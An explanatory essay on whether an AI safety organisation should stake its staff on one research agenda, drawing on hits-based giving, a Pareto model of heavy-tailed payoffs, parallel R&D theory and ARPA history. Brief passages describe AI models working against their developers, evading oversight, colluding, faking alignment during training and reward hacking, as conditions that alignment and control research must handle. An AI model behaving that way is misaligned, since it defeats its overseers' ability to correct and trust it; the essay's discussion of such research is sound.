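# The case for committing an AI safety organisation to one high-risk research bet

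## What the case for commitment says

An organisation working on AI alignment has to decide how many lines of research to pursue at once. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers do not agree on a method that would work for the more capable systems, and the candidate methods often have little in common. A laboratory with thirty researchers could put all of them on one method for several years, or it could split them into five teams of six, give each team a different method, and expect most of the methods to fail.

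Some people argue that an AI safety organisation should put most of its people and money behind one research vision, even one that will probably fail, rather than split its staff, which looks more prudent.

### Research agendas and why researchers disagree about them

A research agenda is a connected set of problems and methods meant to lead to one result, such as a way to verify that a model is safe. Arb Research, which maps the field every year, covered about 70 agendas in 2025. Under its *Methodology*, one agenda can span several organisations and may be held together by a method, an aim or simply the people who lead it.

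The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists many agendas the thirty researchers could choose from. They could try to reverse-engineer neural networks by working out what each component computes. They could work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, on the assumption that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. They could work on control, where researchers assume that a model is already working against its developers and look for procedures that still get useful work out of it. They could also work on Scientist AI, which aims at a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

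Which of these looks promising depends on beliefs that nobody can yet check. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) identifies one such belief, about how closely future AI will resemble present AI. Someone who expects a close resemblance will run experiments on current models, while someone who doubts it has more reason to work from first principles.

People also mean different things by "alignment". In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals: AI that reliably does the task it is given, AI that does not worsen social trends, and AI that does not steer the world towards outcomes people would reject or, at the extreme, take control from them. Work towards one ideal can damage another. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable, but researchers worried about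 a takeover may object that a more competent model that better understands its own situation could evade oversight more effectively.

People also disagree about how hard the problem is. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) presents a fairly hopeful view, in which more capable models have so far also been better aligned, though alignment has not improved fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Others expect present methods to stop working altogether. A survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People in these two clusters will rank different agendas highly.

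### The four arguments

The case for committing anyway consists of four arguments. They often appear together, but each has its own premises, so one could fail even if the others hold.

1. A small number of successes account for most of the value that research produces, and the work behind them usually looked unpromising beforehand. An organisation should therefore accept a high chance of failure in return for a chance at a very large success.
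2. Some important problems yield little to show for years, and are unfashionable partly for that reason. An organisation with several agendas will drift towards whichever produces results soonest. Only an organisation that has committed itself in advance will stay with a slow problem long enough to solve it.
3. Researchers choose problems before the evidence is in, using a judgement, or "research taste", that they cannot fully explain to others. A committee keeps the ideas that all its members can accept and loses the rest. So an organisation should find a person whose taste it trusts and build around that person's vision.
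4. ARPA, the US military's research agency, and Bell Labs, the laboratory of the telephone company AT&T, trusted chosen individuals with money and freedom, and famous results followed. An alignment organisation that wants results of that kind should copy the arrangement.

Advocates also argue that only full commitment gives an agenda a fair test. If six people try an agenda for a year and fail, nobody can tell whether the agenda was wrong or the team was too small.

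### Hits-based giving

The argument from rare successes has a well-known source outside alignment research. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published *Hits-Based Giving*, an essay on why the organisation would fund work it expected to fail.

Karnofsky starts from expected value, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. He counts a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths as equally good as a grant of the same size with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Expected value alone is therefore no reason to prefer either caution or risk, and the case for risk has to rest on the opportunities available. Karnofsky suspects that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for a large number of failures, and he is willing to back projects that are more than 90% likely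 to fail.

Karnofsky's evidence is mostly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution. Katharine McCormick was, by one account, the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that such examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since people remember the bets that paid off. He replies that these donors would have appeared on fairly short lists of prominent philanthropists in their areas before they made the gifts. That helps somewhat, but we would also need to know how the other philanthropists on those lists fared.

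Karnofsky concludes from this that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence in advance, because gathering it takes sustained, well-funded work, and an idea that has already received such work is no longer neglected. The funder should not defer to expert consensus either, for much the same reason, though he thinks it would be a bad sign if no experienced person shared the funder's view. Where experts disagree, the funder should learn enough to take a side. By that standard, a funder could back an alignment agenda that divides the experts but should be wary of one they all reject.

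Karnofsky also wants few people to make the decisions, because a compromise among many perspectives tends to produce a defensible choice and rarely an exceptional one. He acknowledges that all this can look arrogant, and sometimes be arrogant. As safeguards, he proposes stating one's doubts openly, studying the case against one's own idea, and dealing honestly with others.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has become somewhat more guarded. Its *Hits-Based Giving* keeps the arithmetic of the two grants and the distrust of consensus, but the funder now expects many of its grants to perform about as well as forecast, with some achieving nothing and a few accounting for a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this, along with the real downsides of failed bets, as a practical reason to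 sometimes prefer safer options. It also declines projects when it is not sure what success would look like, which would be a problem for an alignment organisation with an inspiring vision but no stated criteria for success.

The funder's record is mixed. In 2017 it began supporting David Baker's laboratory, which wanted to apply machine learning to protein design, then an unproven approach. Baker won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. The funder's grants for gene drives against malaria have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives.

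Both statements concern a funder with many grants. A funder that makes twenty independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has about an 88% chance of at least one success, while an organisation with one such agenda has a 10% chance. Coefficient Giving also divides its money between different views of what does the most good, and its *Worldview Diversification* cites diminishing returns as one practical reason. An organisation with a single agenda resembles one of the grants, so the funder's reasoning does not automatically apply to it.

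Another gap is that Karnofsky's argument recommends long shots, but five long shots satisfy it as well as one. Issawiki's *There is pressure to rush into a technical agenda* describes a stronger premise that some people hold about alignment, that most likely only one technical agenda will turn out useful and the others will have been good only in expectation. If that is true, and the useful agenda is one of the laboratory's five candidates but nobody knows which, committing all thirty researchers to one candidate gives a one-in-five chance of working on the right one. That is better than five teams of six, one on each candidate, only if thirty people are more than five times as likely to succeed at the right agenda as six.

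### Who is doing the committing

The same word, commitment, covers decisions by quite different parties.

- A researcher commits by spending years of a career on one problem.
- A team commits by sharing one problem and a set of methods.
- An organisation commits by putting most of its staff and budget on one agenda.
- A funder commits by giving most of its money to one agenda, whoever carries it out.
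- A field has committed when most of its organisations and funders have made the same choice, which can happen without anyone having intended it.

A field can pursue a variety of agendas even if each organisation commits to just one. If there were five alignment organisations of thirty people and five agendas, each organisation could put six people on every agenda or all thirty on a different one. Either way, the field would have thirty people on each agenda. The choice would affect who those people talk to every day, who decides when to stop, and how much of an organisation is lost when an idea fails.

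An argument for variety across the field does not by itself show that any one laboratory should diversify. Krakovna wanted different teams to work under different assumptions so that at least some would be right, and valued the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small and controversial theoretical group, because nobody else was exploring its combination of assumptions. A specialist organisation can therefore add to the field's variety by keeping to one approach. *There should be more AI safety orgs* also proposes spreading the field's bets through new organisations. This reasoning holds only as long as others are covering the alternatives.

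### Patience and taste

The argument from patience has some support in a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety and security research on a five-point scale, both for importance and for whether $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. "Eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it internally represents as true, scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for progress. *Expert Survey* concludes that areas with scores like these probably need larger programmes lasting several years. Six of the ten top-ranked areas involved evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so an organisation that followed the ranking would mostly build tests.

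These numbers rest on few responses (eight people rated latent knowledge), and asking about a two-year period naturally disadvantages slow work, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. A bigger problem is that an organisation can be patient without committing to a single bet. One with several agendas could promise a team of six ten years of salary and leave it alone. The advocate replies that such promises are rarely kept in a bad year, because managers who are short of money cut the team that has no results, and only an organisation with no other agenda lacks that option. This claim about how managers behave should be tested against the history of actual laboratories.

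In *Research Taste Exercises*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2021) explains that good judgement is scarce because testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of direct feedback on their taste each year. Olah also describes students who adjust their interests to suit an adviser and end up with ideas "optimized for compromise rather than quality", which is the same complaint Karnofsky makes about committees.

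In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured how much researchers' tastes differ by having ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. When others had scored the same two proposals, a researcher's preference between them matched theirs 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgements that researchers had discussed with a partner and then held with strong confidence. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal.

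An advocate of individual vision can take this disagreement as confirmation that taste is personal. A sceptic might answer that judgements this scattered may reflect little skill. The proposals were also for short empirical projects rather than decade-long visions. The experiment does count against the idea that discussion only dilutes good judgement, since some of the disagreement was plain error that a second reader could catch. Olah warns against growing too attached to one direction, and suggests setting aside a week or two every year or two to ask what one would work on if starting from scratch.

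### The case for several agendas in one organisation

Internal pluralism is the view that a single organisation should run several agendas itself. Its advocates can accept nearly everything above about hits and taste. They would give each of the five teams a leader with strong views and let that leader decide, so the organisation would not have to know in advance whose taste was good. It could compare the teams and move people from a stalled agenda to a promising one without shutting down. The head of a single-agenda laboratory has much less reason to notice that the agenda is failing, because their reputation and payroll both depend on it.

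A further reason comes from alignment, where developers may need several safety methods at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) criticise the "unitary model", the search for one extremely dependable technique. They prefer defence in depth, in which any one of several protections can prevent a disaster if the others fail. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, compared with 1% for a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

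That calculation assumes that the techniques fail independently. If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, the risk is still 10%. Dung and Mai therefore checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as AI systems colluding with each other or a model pretending during training to share its developers' aims. Their analysis is theoretical and, by their own account, highly exploratory. Two of the techniques, training on feedback from another AI and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, were vulnerable to the same six conditions. A laboratory with a team on each would be making something close to a single bet. Debate and representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal representations of concepts, had largely complementary weaknesses. Research on a less reliable technique can therefore be worth more than research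 on a better one, if the less reliable technique fails in different circumstances from the others.

This is a strong argument for having several techniques available when someone deploys a powerful system, but a weaker one about how a single laboratory should assign its staff, since the techniques can come from different laboratories. Dung and Mai themselves regard Scientist AI as promising on paper but too costly for private companies to pursue under competition. They suggest that well-funded, mission-based public initiatives may be better placed to attempt it.

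## What heavy-tailed payoffs do and do not imply

The argument from rare successes assumes that the value of research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects produce much of the total. Wealth is also heavy-tailed, but height is not, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. There is good evidence of heavy tails wherever people have been able to measure research outcomes. But heavy tails alone do not imply that an organisation should back a single agenda, and in the simplest model it usually should not.

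### Evidence from inventions and papers

*Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) covers eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. In every set, the most valuable tenth accounted for between 48% and 93% of total returns.

In *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) compare the payoffs from several kinds of innovation. For 772 German inventions with patents filed in 1977, they asked the owners what the patents had been worth. The top tenth accounted for 88% of the value. They also had data on royalties from university patents, gains and losses on 1,053 venture capital investments, and estimated profits from new drugs. The top tenth took about 60% of the value among the start-ups, and 55% and 48% in two groups of drugs. These samples leave out many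 early failures. The German sample, for example, includes only patents whose owners had paid to renew them for the full term. Value would probably be more concentrated in a sample that included every idea.

One of the eight sets followed 110 high-technology companies from their stock market flotations in the mid-1980s to the end of 1995. A $1,000 stake in Adobe grew to $77,565, while 35 of the companies were delisted. An investor who had put $1,000 into each of the 110 would have had $534,580, only slightly more than the $501,908 from putting the same money into the NASDAQ index. A heavy tail means that a few projects hold most of the value, but the average project may still return little more than an ordinary investment.

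Scherer and colleagues also simulated 100 companies with identical prospects, whose values rose or fell at random every month. After ten years, the top ten companies held 67% of the total value, close to the 62% held by the top tenth of the real companies. So a large gap between winners and losers does not show that anyone could have spotted the winners beforehand.

Citations to scientific papers follow a similar pattern. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) examines 2,887 physicists with publishing careers of at least 20 years. Only 5% of them ever wrote a paper that received 200 or more citations within ten years of publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between.

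To explain this, Sinatra and colleagues treat a paper's citations as the project's potential, which the scientist draws at random, multiplied by a personal factor Q, which stays roughly constant through a career. They estimate that, on a log scale, the variance of potential is more than four times that of Q. *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?* (2016) examined a larger collection of about two million papers and found that only 7.41% had more than 50 citations.

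Citations are a poor measure of value, though. According to *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), about 80% of them are copied from the reference lists of other papers, so a paper that already has many citations tends to collect more. A model of this copying could reproduce the differences between physicists without assuming differences in talent. Some of the heavy tail would then come from how scientists cite, and would be weak evidence of how much the papers contributed.

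### How far this carries over to alignment

The claim that alignment research has heavy-tailed payoffs is based on analogy, because nobody has measured the value of an alignment agenda. Agendas have no market price, and their main benefit would be the absence of a catastrophe.

The analogy with patents and venture capital is plausible, but it has weak points. An alignment agenda's value is capped, because it can at most remove all of the risk, while a patent can be worth billions if the market is large enough. An agenda can also do harm, for instance by giving developers false confidence in a dangerous system, whereas a venture capitalist can lose only the money invested. And an agenda's value depends on what other researchers achieve, since a new method for catching a deceptive model is worth less if a good one already exists.

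If we grant the heavy tail anyway, we can ask what it implies for a laboratory that has to divide a fixed budget.

### A small model

Suppose a laboratory has ten candidate agendas and cannot tell in advance which are better. An agenda's value is what it would yield if it got the whole budget, and these values follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. The chance that an agenda is worth more than v is then v to the power −a, where a is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. One agenda in a thousand is worth more than 10 when a = 3, compared with about one in thirty when a = 1.5.

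An agenda that gets a share s of the budget yields its value times s^b, where b describes the returns to effort. Ten times the resources produce ten times the result if b = 1, but only about twice the result if b = 0.3.

In the simplest case, results add up, as when ten separate tools each remove some of the risk. Ten agendas with a tenth of the budget each then yield, on average, 10 to the power (1 − b) times as much as one agenda with the whole budget. Funding a single agenda chosen blindly is better only if b exceeds 1, so that doubling an agenda's resources more than doubles its average yield. This comparison doesn't depend on the tail index, so rare, enormous successes don't affect it.

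Often, though, only the best result counts, because developers will use one method and drop the others. A single agenda chosen at random has an expected value of a/(a − 1), which is 3.0 when a = 1.5. The expected value of the best of n agendas is the product of k/(k − 1/a) for every k from 1 to n, which is 12.6 for ten agendas with a = 1.5. Each of the ten gets a tenth of the budget, so we multiply 12.6 by (1/10)^b before comparing it with 3.0. Funding one agenda and funding ten break even when b is about 0.62.

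| Distribution of agenda values | One agenda | Best of ten, before the budget split | Concentration wins if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | 1.5 | 2.95 | 0.29 |
| a = 1.5 | 3.0 | 12.6 | 0.62 |
| a = 1.5, and half the agendas are worthless | 1.5 | 7.9 | 0.72 |
| a = 1.5, and nine in ten are worthless | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.91 |

So a heavier tail favours spreading the budget, although the argument from rare successes might seem to favour concentrating it. A laboratory that picks one agenda blindly will usually get an ordinary one, since half of all picks are worth less than 1.6 when a = 1.5. Ten agendas are much more likely to include an exceptional one, which can be valuable enough to make up for being understaffed.

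The last two rows of the table allow for failure, unlike the basic model, in which every agenda is worth at least 1. When nine in ten agendas are worthless, about the odds Karnofsky was willing to accept, concentrating is better only if returns are nearly proportional to effort. In the extreme case where exactly one agenda has any value, as in the earlier example of thirty researchers and five candidates, the break-even point is b = 1, so the thirty would need to get five times as much out of an agenda as six could. With a = 1.5 and no worthless agendas, they would need to get about 2.7 times as much.

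If anything, a tail index of 1.5 understates how heavy the tail is. When Scherer and colleagues fitted a Pareto curve to the most valuable part of each sample, the index was 1.36 and 1.22 for the two groups of drugs and below 1 for everything else, including 0.87 for the German patents. Below 1, the Pareto distribution has no finite average, so we have to compare medians. At 0.87, concentration has the higher median only if b exceeds about 1. These figures are only a rough guide, because a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out, usually fitted the full samples better, and alignment agendas may follow neither curve.

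Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, got a similar result from a simulated dartboard with 100 payoffs drawn from a log-normal distribution. With perfect aim and a cost of $6,000 per throw, the player would throw about 22 darts, one at each payoff that exceeds the cost. With random aim, 50 throws gave the best average result. Scherer concludes that more skewed outcomes call for more parallel attempts. But his player can always buy another full-sized dart, while a laboratory with thirty people has to make each project smaller to run more of them, so b matters for the laboratory but not for Scherer's player.

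Spreading effort across many projects does not guarantee success either. Scherer and Harhoff found that returns to innovation are so skewed that even a large portfolio carries considerable risk.

### What would justify concentration

Heavy tails justify a single bet only with a further assumption, such as a minimum effort below which an agenda yields nothing. This is realistic for work that requires training large models, but less so for theory, where two or three people can make progress. Even then, the minimum rules out only splits that leave agendas below it. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.3, if an agenda needs at least a fifth of the budget, ten agendas would yield nothing, but five would yield 4.9, compared with 3.0 from one. If an agenda needs half the budget, two would yield about 3.7. The minimum would force a laboratory of thirty people to choose one agenda only if fifteen people working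 on an agenda would achieve nothing.

Increasing returns are also possible. Thirty people on one agenda can share software and check each other's work, and some agendas have parts that are useless on their own. But people also get in each other's way, and the best ideas for an agenda may occur to the first six people who work on it. Scherer, writing about weapons development, expected diminishing returns from assigning more talent to a project. Returns could also rise at first and fall later, in which case the laboratory should give each agenda enough people to get past the early stage and then start another. An advocate of a single bet would then have to argue that returns are still rising at thirty people.

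The advocate can also claim skill at picking agendas. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.3, ten agendas yield about 6.3 between them, so a laboratory that funds only one must pick an agenda about 2.1 times as valuable as a random one to do as well. Reliably picking the second-best of the ten would not be enough, because its expected value is only 4.2. If the laboratory either finds the best agenda or picks at random from the other nine, it has to find the best about 41% of the time to match spreading its budget across all ten, compared with 10% by chance.

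Staff who suit one agenda can provide part of this advantage. If a laboratory's researchers are twice as productive at reading the internals of neural networks as at anything else, that agenda is worth about twice as much to their laboratory as to an average one.

But a laboratory can use the same skill to choose a portfolio. Suppose it can narrow ten agendas to the best two but cannot tell which is better. Betting everything on one of them yields 8.4 on average, while splitting the budget between them yields 10.2. A laboratory gets the full benefit of a single bet only if it can tell the best agenda from the second best.

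Records that would show how well people pick bets are hard to find. The post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* warned that hits-based giving could amount to random giving if the selection is poor, and announced $1,500 for a study of large foundations' hits and misses. The project stalled in 2017 because too few foundations had published their grants.

### Trying several agendas before choosing

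So far the laboratory has had to divide its budget once, with no chance to change the division later. A real laboratory can start several agendas, see how they go, and then commit. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied this problem in the 1950s and 1960s.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled a development programme that runs competing projects in its early, cheap stages. He thought the case for this was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

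In a 1961 paper, Nelson illustrated the value of parallel development with a fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer works through. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two in parallel, the Air Force is more likely to have a good design to finish, so the expected total falls to $88 million and 50.8 months. If each month of delay costs a further $1 million, three prototypes have the lowest expected cost.

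Scherer points out that Nelson ignored the option of building one prototype and starting a second only if the first is poor. Building up to three prototypes in sequence lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million, but the programme takes 65.7 months. The better choice depends on how much a delay matters, so an alignment laboratory that expects dangerous systems soon has more reason to run its early trials in parallel.

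In both versions the Air Force ends up committing to one design. Nelson's argument is about when to commit, and it depends on a cheap early test that separates good designs from poor ones. Advocates of patience doubt that alignment has such a test, because they expect the best agendas to produce few visible results for years. If they are right, a laboratory that runs five short trials would pay for all five and learn little, and it might even drop the best agenda because it was slow.

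Early impressions can also mislead people who commit too soon. The US atomic bomb programme initially supported five methods of producing fissionable material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. As Scherer recounts, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 officials considered gaseous diffusion and centrifuges the best options. The centrifuges proved intractable, and in November 1942 the programme cancelled the plant it had authorised for them. A programme that had committed to centrifuges in 1941 would have had nothing to fall back on. (Centrifuges did work in the end, and poorer countries later came to prefer them.)

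Advocates of high-risk research can find better support in Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Weitzman imagines a set of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward, a cost to open and a delay before the contents are known. The searcher opens boxes one at a time and, at the end, keeps the best reward found. The problem is to decide which order to open them in.

His example is a research department looking for a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies but will use only one.

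- Alpha costs 15 and takes one period. It saves 100 or 55, with equal probability.
- Omega costs 20 and takes two periods. It saves 240 with a probability of 20%, and otherwise nothing.

With interest at 10% per period, developing only alpha has an expected value of 55.5, and developing only omega has an expected value of 19.7. The department should still start with omega, even though alpha looks better on every ordinary measure. Starting with omega and developing alpha only if omega fails has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha and developing omega only if alpha turns out badly.

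Weitzman's general rule gives each box a reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. In this example, the reservation price is about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. A larger possible success raises a box's reservation price, but rewards below that price don't affect it, however bad they are, because the searcher can always move on to another box. Weitzman concludes that unlikely projects with high payoffs should be "prime candidates for early investigation".

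*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains the intuition with a similar pair of boxes. A searcher who opens the safer box first should then open the risky one, whatever the safer one contained. Opening the risky box first is more informative because a big success there can end the search.

This supports trying the long shot first, provided the department can stop. In 80% of cases omega fails and the department turns to alpha. Without that second step, the plan is worth 19.7 instead of 56.3. An organisation that has hired everyone for omega, and told its funders that omega is the only hope, may find it very hard to switch. Choosing the right order also adds only 0.4 in this example (56.3 against 55.9), far less than the 36.6 lost by being stuck with omega.

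Weitzman lists several things his model leaves out, some of which matter a great deal for alignment. The model has no deadline. If the laboratory has time to finish only one agenda before powerful AI arrives, it has to compare the agendas as single bets, which favours alpha in this example. The model's searcher also learns for certain what is in a box after opening it, while an alignment agenda can go on for years without clearly succeeding or failing. A real laboratory can also run two projects at once or abandon one halfway, which the model does not allow.

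### Why a field may benefit from stubborn organisations

A laboratory that makes a poor bet can still be useful to everyone else. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that a scientific community sometimes does better if a few people keep working on a theory that everyone could reasonably consider inferior. If a hundred chemists all prefer the same theory, the hundredth adds very little by working on it, but might discover something important by working on its rival. Yet if each chemist works on the theory the evidence favours, nobody will work on the rival. Kitcher therefore thinks we may have reason to be grateful to the "stubborn minority" who do.

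Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, begins with the history of peptic ulcer research. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but most researchers gave up on the idea after a large study in 1954 failed to find any. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods, observe their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and move to whichever method looks better. If every scientist sees everyone's results, a run of unlucky results can lead the whole community to abandon the better method permanently.

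Zollman found two ways to prevent this: the scientists can see fewer of each other's results, or they can start with opinions so strong that it takes a lot of evidence to change them. Either helps, but the two together are worse than either alone, because the scientists then keep disagreeing after the evidence should have settled the question. An alignment organisation built around one person's vision is a lot like a scientist with strong opinions. On Zollman's account, it helps the field most if it publishes its results and follows other people's. If it is both stubborn and isolated, it could continue with a failed agenda long after others have the evidence against it.

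Models of this kind are too simple to be used to decide how much researchers in a field should communicate. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that the benefit of limited communication does not persist when the model's parameters change. The broader point, that a community should keep several options open for a while before settling on one, has proved more robust.

Krakovna's call for AI safety teams with different assumptions is a version of this argument. Her 2017 essay also looked for gaps in what the existing teams covered. She wanted more experiments on reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, because most proposals for dealing with it were quite abstract. Few people were studying AI systems made up of separately trained parts that could check one another. She also suggested that grantmakers discard weak proposals and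 choose among the rest by lottery, which would stop a few reviewers' tastes from shaping the whole field.

Krakovna ended with the familiar advice to diversify. In forum discussions of such advice, one alignment researcher has objected that the comparison with finance is misleading. Investors diversify because they dislike variance and will give up some expected return to reduce it. People working on AI safety want to minimise the probability of a catastrophe, so they care about how much each additional person contributes, not about variance itself. The researcher added that alignment work might reduce the risk only once it is fully mature. Because reaching that point would be very hard, the right decision could be to put everyone on the approach that fits the most likely route to artificial general intelligence.

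The objection about variance is correct, but it does not remove the case for spreading effort. The Pareto model with a = 1.5 compares only expected values, with no penalty for risk, and spreading still has the higher expected value unless returns to effort are fairly high. The point about maturity is more serious. It means that an agenda needs a very large minimum effort to achieve anything. If that minimum is more than half of what the whole field can muster, the field should choose one agenda. If it is more than one organisation can muster but much less than the field can, organisations should join forces on a few agendas, and a laboratory working alone on its own agenda would achieve nothing.

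The field would also have to know which route to general AI is most likely, and its record there is not encouraging. Safety researchers once put a very large share of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards, partly because it looked like the most promising path. Progress then came at least as much from other kinds of deep learning, which few of them had been studying. The researcher who raised the point about maturity agreed, on balance, that a varied portfolio is probably good because the field learns from trying different things.

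## ARPA and its program managers

Advocates of commitment often point to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the United States set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), it has no laboratories of its own. It pays companies and universities to do research, and its program managers choose much of that work. DARPA has reported having roughly 100 program managers and 250 programmes, and its budget in the 2010s was about $3 billion a year. An average manager therefore ran two or three programmes and spent about 1% of the agency's money. DARPA gives individual managers a great deal of freedom, but it divides its money among about a hundred of them.

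### How a program manager works

In Statecraft's interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott describes the job of program manager, which he held from 2017 to 2023. Elliott had a doctorate in particle physics and was about to take leave from the University of Chicago to run a startup when a DARPA manager he had met once called him. The job interview was mainly a practice pitch for a research programme. DARPA looked for ambitious ideas, drive and communication skills, and paid little attention to management experience. Elliott estimates that nine in ten new managers change or drop the idea they pitched. He pitched AI for scientific modelling, but the first programme he launched was on AI that could understand a small team well enough to coach it.

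Once hired, a manager has to persuade the agency to pay for a programme. According to DARPA's account of its own methods (2016), the manager spends months revising the proposal, first within their technical office and then for an agency-wide council. The manager has to answer questions that George Heilmeier, the director in the mid-1970s, drew up for every new programme: what the manager is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new about the approach, who would care if it worked, what it would cost, what the risks and payoffs are, and what midterm and final "exams" would show whether the programme is succeeding. DARPA, like Karnofsky, distrusts committees, so the director and deputy director then make the decision themselves.

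A doubtful idea can start with a small grant, called a "seedling". *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta) describes one for the Stanford mathematician Gunnar Carlsson, who wanted to use topology, the study of shape, to analyse large data sets. Because Carlsson's group found patterns that existing methods had missed, the director approved a full programme lasting several years.

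Next, the manager publishes a call for proposals and chooses which ones to fund, and the heads of the office approve the choice. Elliott split his teamwork programme between groups that built the AI, groups that studied the psychology of teams, and a separate group that designed the experiments and evaluated everyone's results. Outside experts advise on proposals, but the agency can overrule them. DARPA tells of an engineer who promised armour that would make vehicles five times as likely to survive a roadside bomb. The experts recommended rejecting the idea because they thought a twofold improvement was probably the limit. DARPA paid for the work anyway, and survivability improved tenfold. To draw a lesson from this story, we would need to know how often the agency overruled its experts and turned out to be wrong.

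The manager sets milestones at the start and then monitors the work closely. Elliott held meetings every six months, sometimes with 200 people, as well as working-group calls five times a week and day-long site visits. He briefed his superiors about once a year. He could also change course without ending a programme. He had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on older methods of extracting causal knowledge from text when large language models arrived. He discarded most of that system and used a fine-tuned model instead, which worked at least as well on the first attempt.

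DARPA can also end a programme. ALASA, for example, was meant to launch small satellites cheaply on a rocket carried up by an aircraft. Tests showed that the rocket's fuel was dangerously volatile, and commercial companies were already bringing down the cost of launches, so DARPA stopped developing the rocket at the end of 2015. Failure does not have to damage the manager's reputation. Both test flights of a hypersonic glider ended after about nine minutes of a planned thirty, but DARPA still named Chris Schulz, who ran the project, its program manager of the year for 2011.

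Managers usually leave after four or five years, and their identity badges show the date. According to DARPA, this creates urgency and brings in new ideas. The turnover also makes programmes easier to stop, since new managers have no particular loyalty to the ones they inherit.

### Licklider's office and the ARPANET

In 1962 ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run a new office for computing research. Most computer users at the time handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for the results. Licklider wanted them to work with the machine directly. ARPA bet roughly $10 million a year on his idea, about 4% of its budget of about $250 million. Much of the rest went to missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests.

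Licklider could spend that budget more or less as he liked. He chose the research groups himself, without outside review, and gave large grants to a handful of them. At MIT he funded work on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. He also supported Douglas Engelbart at the Stanford Research Institute, who in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, on-screen text editing and a video call. Elliott says in the Statecraft interview that everybody in computing had considered Engelbart a lunatic.

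In April 1963 Licklider sent his research groups a memo about how their computers might work together as a network. He left in 1964, before anyone had built one. Ivan Sutherland took over the office, followed by Robert Taylor, who had three terminals in his room because each connected to a different distant computer. In 1966 Taylor asked Charles Herzfeld, ARPA's director, for money to link the computers that the office was paying for, and Herzfeld moved $1 million from missile defence. Taylor recruited the engineer Lawrence Roberts, who had already linked a computer in Massachusetts to one in California, to design the network. Some of the research groups did not want to share their machines, but they depended on ARPA's money. The first message on the ARPANET, from which the internet developed, went from Los Angeles to the Stanford Research Institute in October 1969.

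This is good evidence for trusting individuals. Ruina let Licklider spend money on an unusual idea, and a panel of reviewers might well have turned Engelbart down. But Licklider stayed for only two years, and the ARPANET came five years after he left. His successors could have dropped the idea, but they kept it going because they also believed in it and because the office by then had a group of researchers and a small experiment to build on. The office and a series of managers supported the idea for years, without anyone having to devote a whole career to it.

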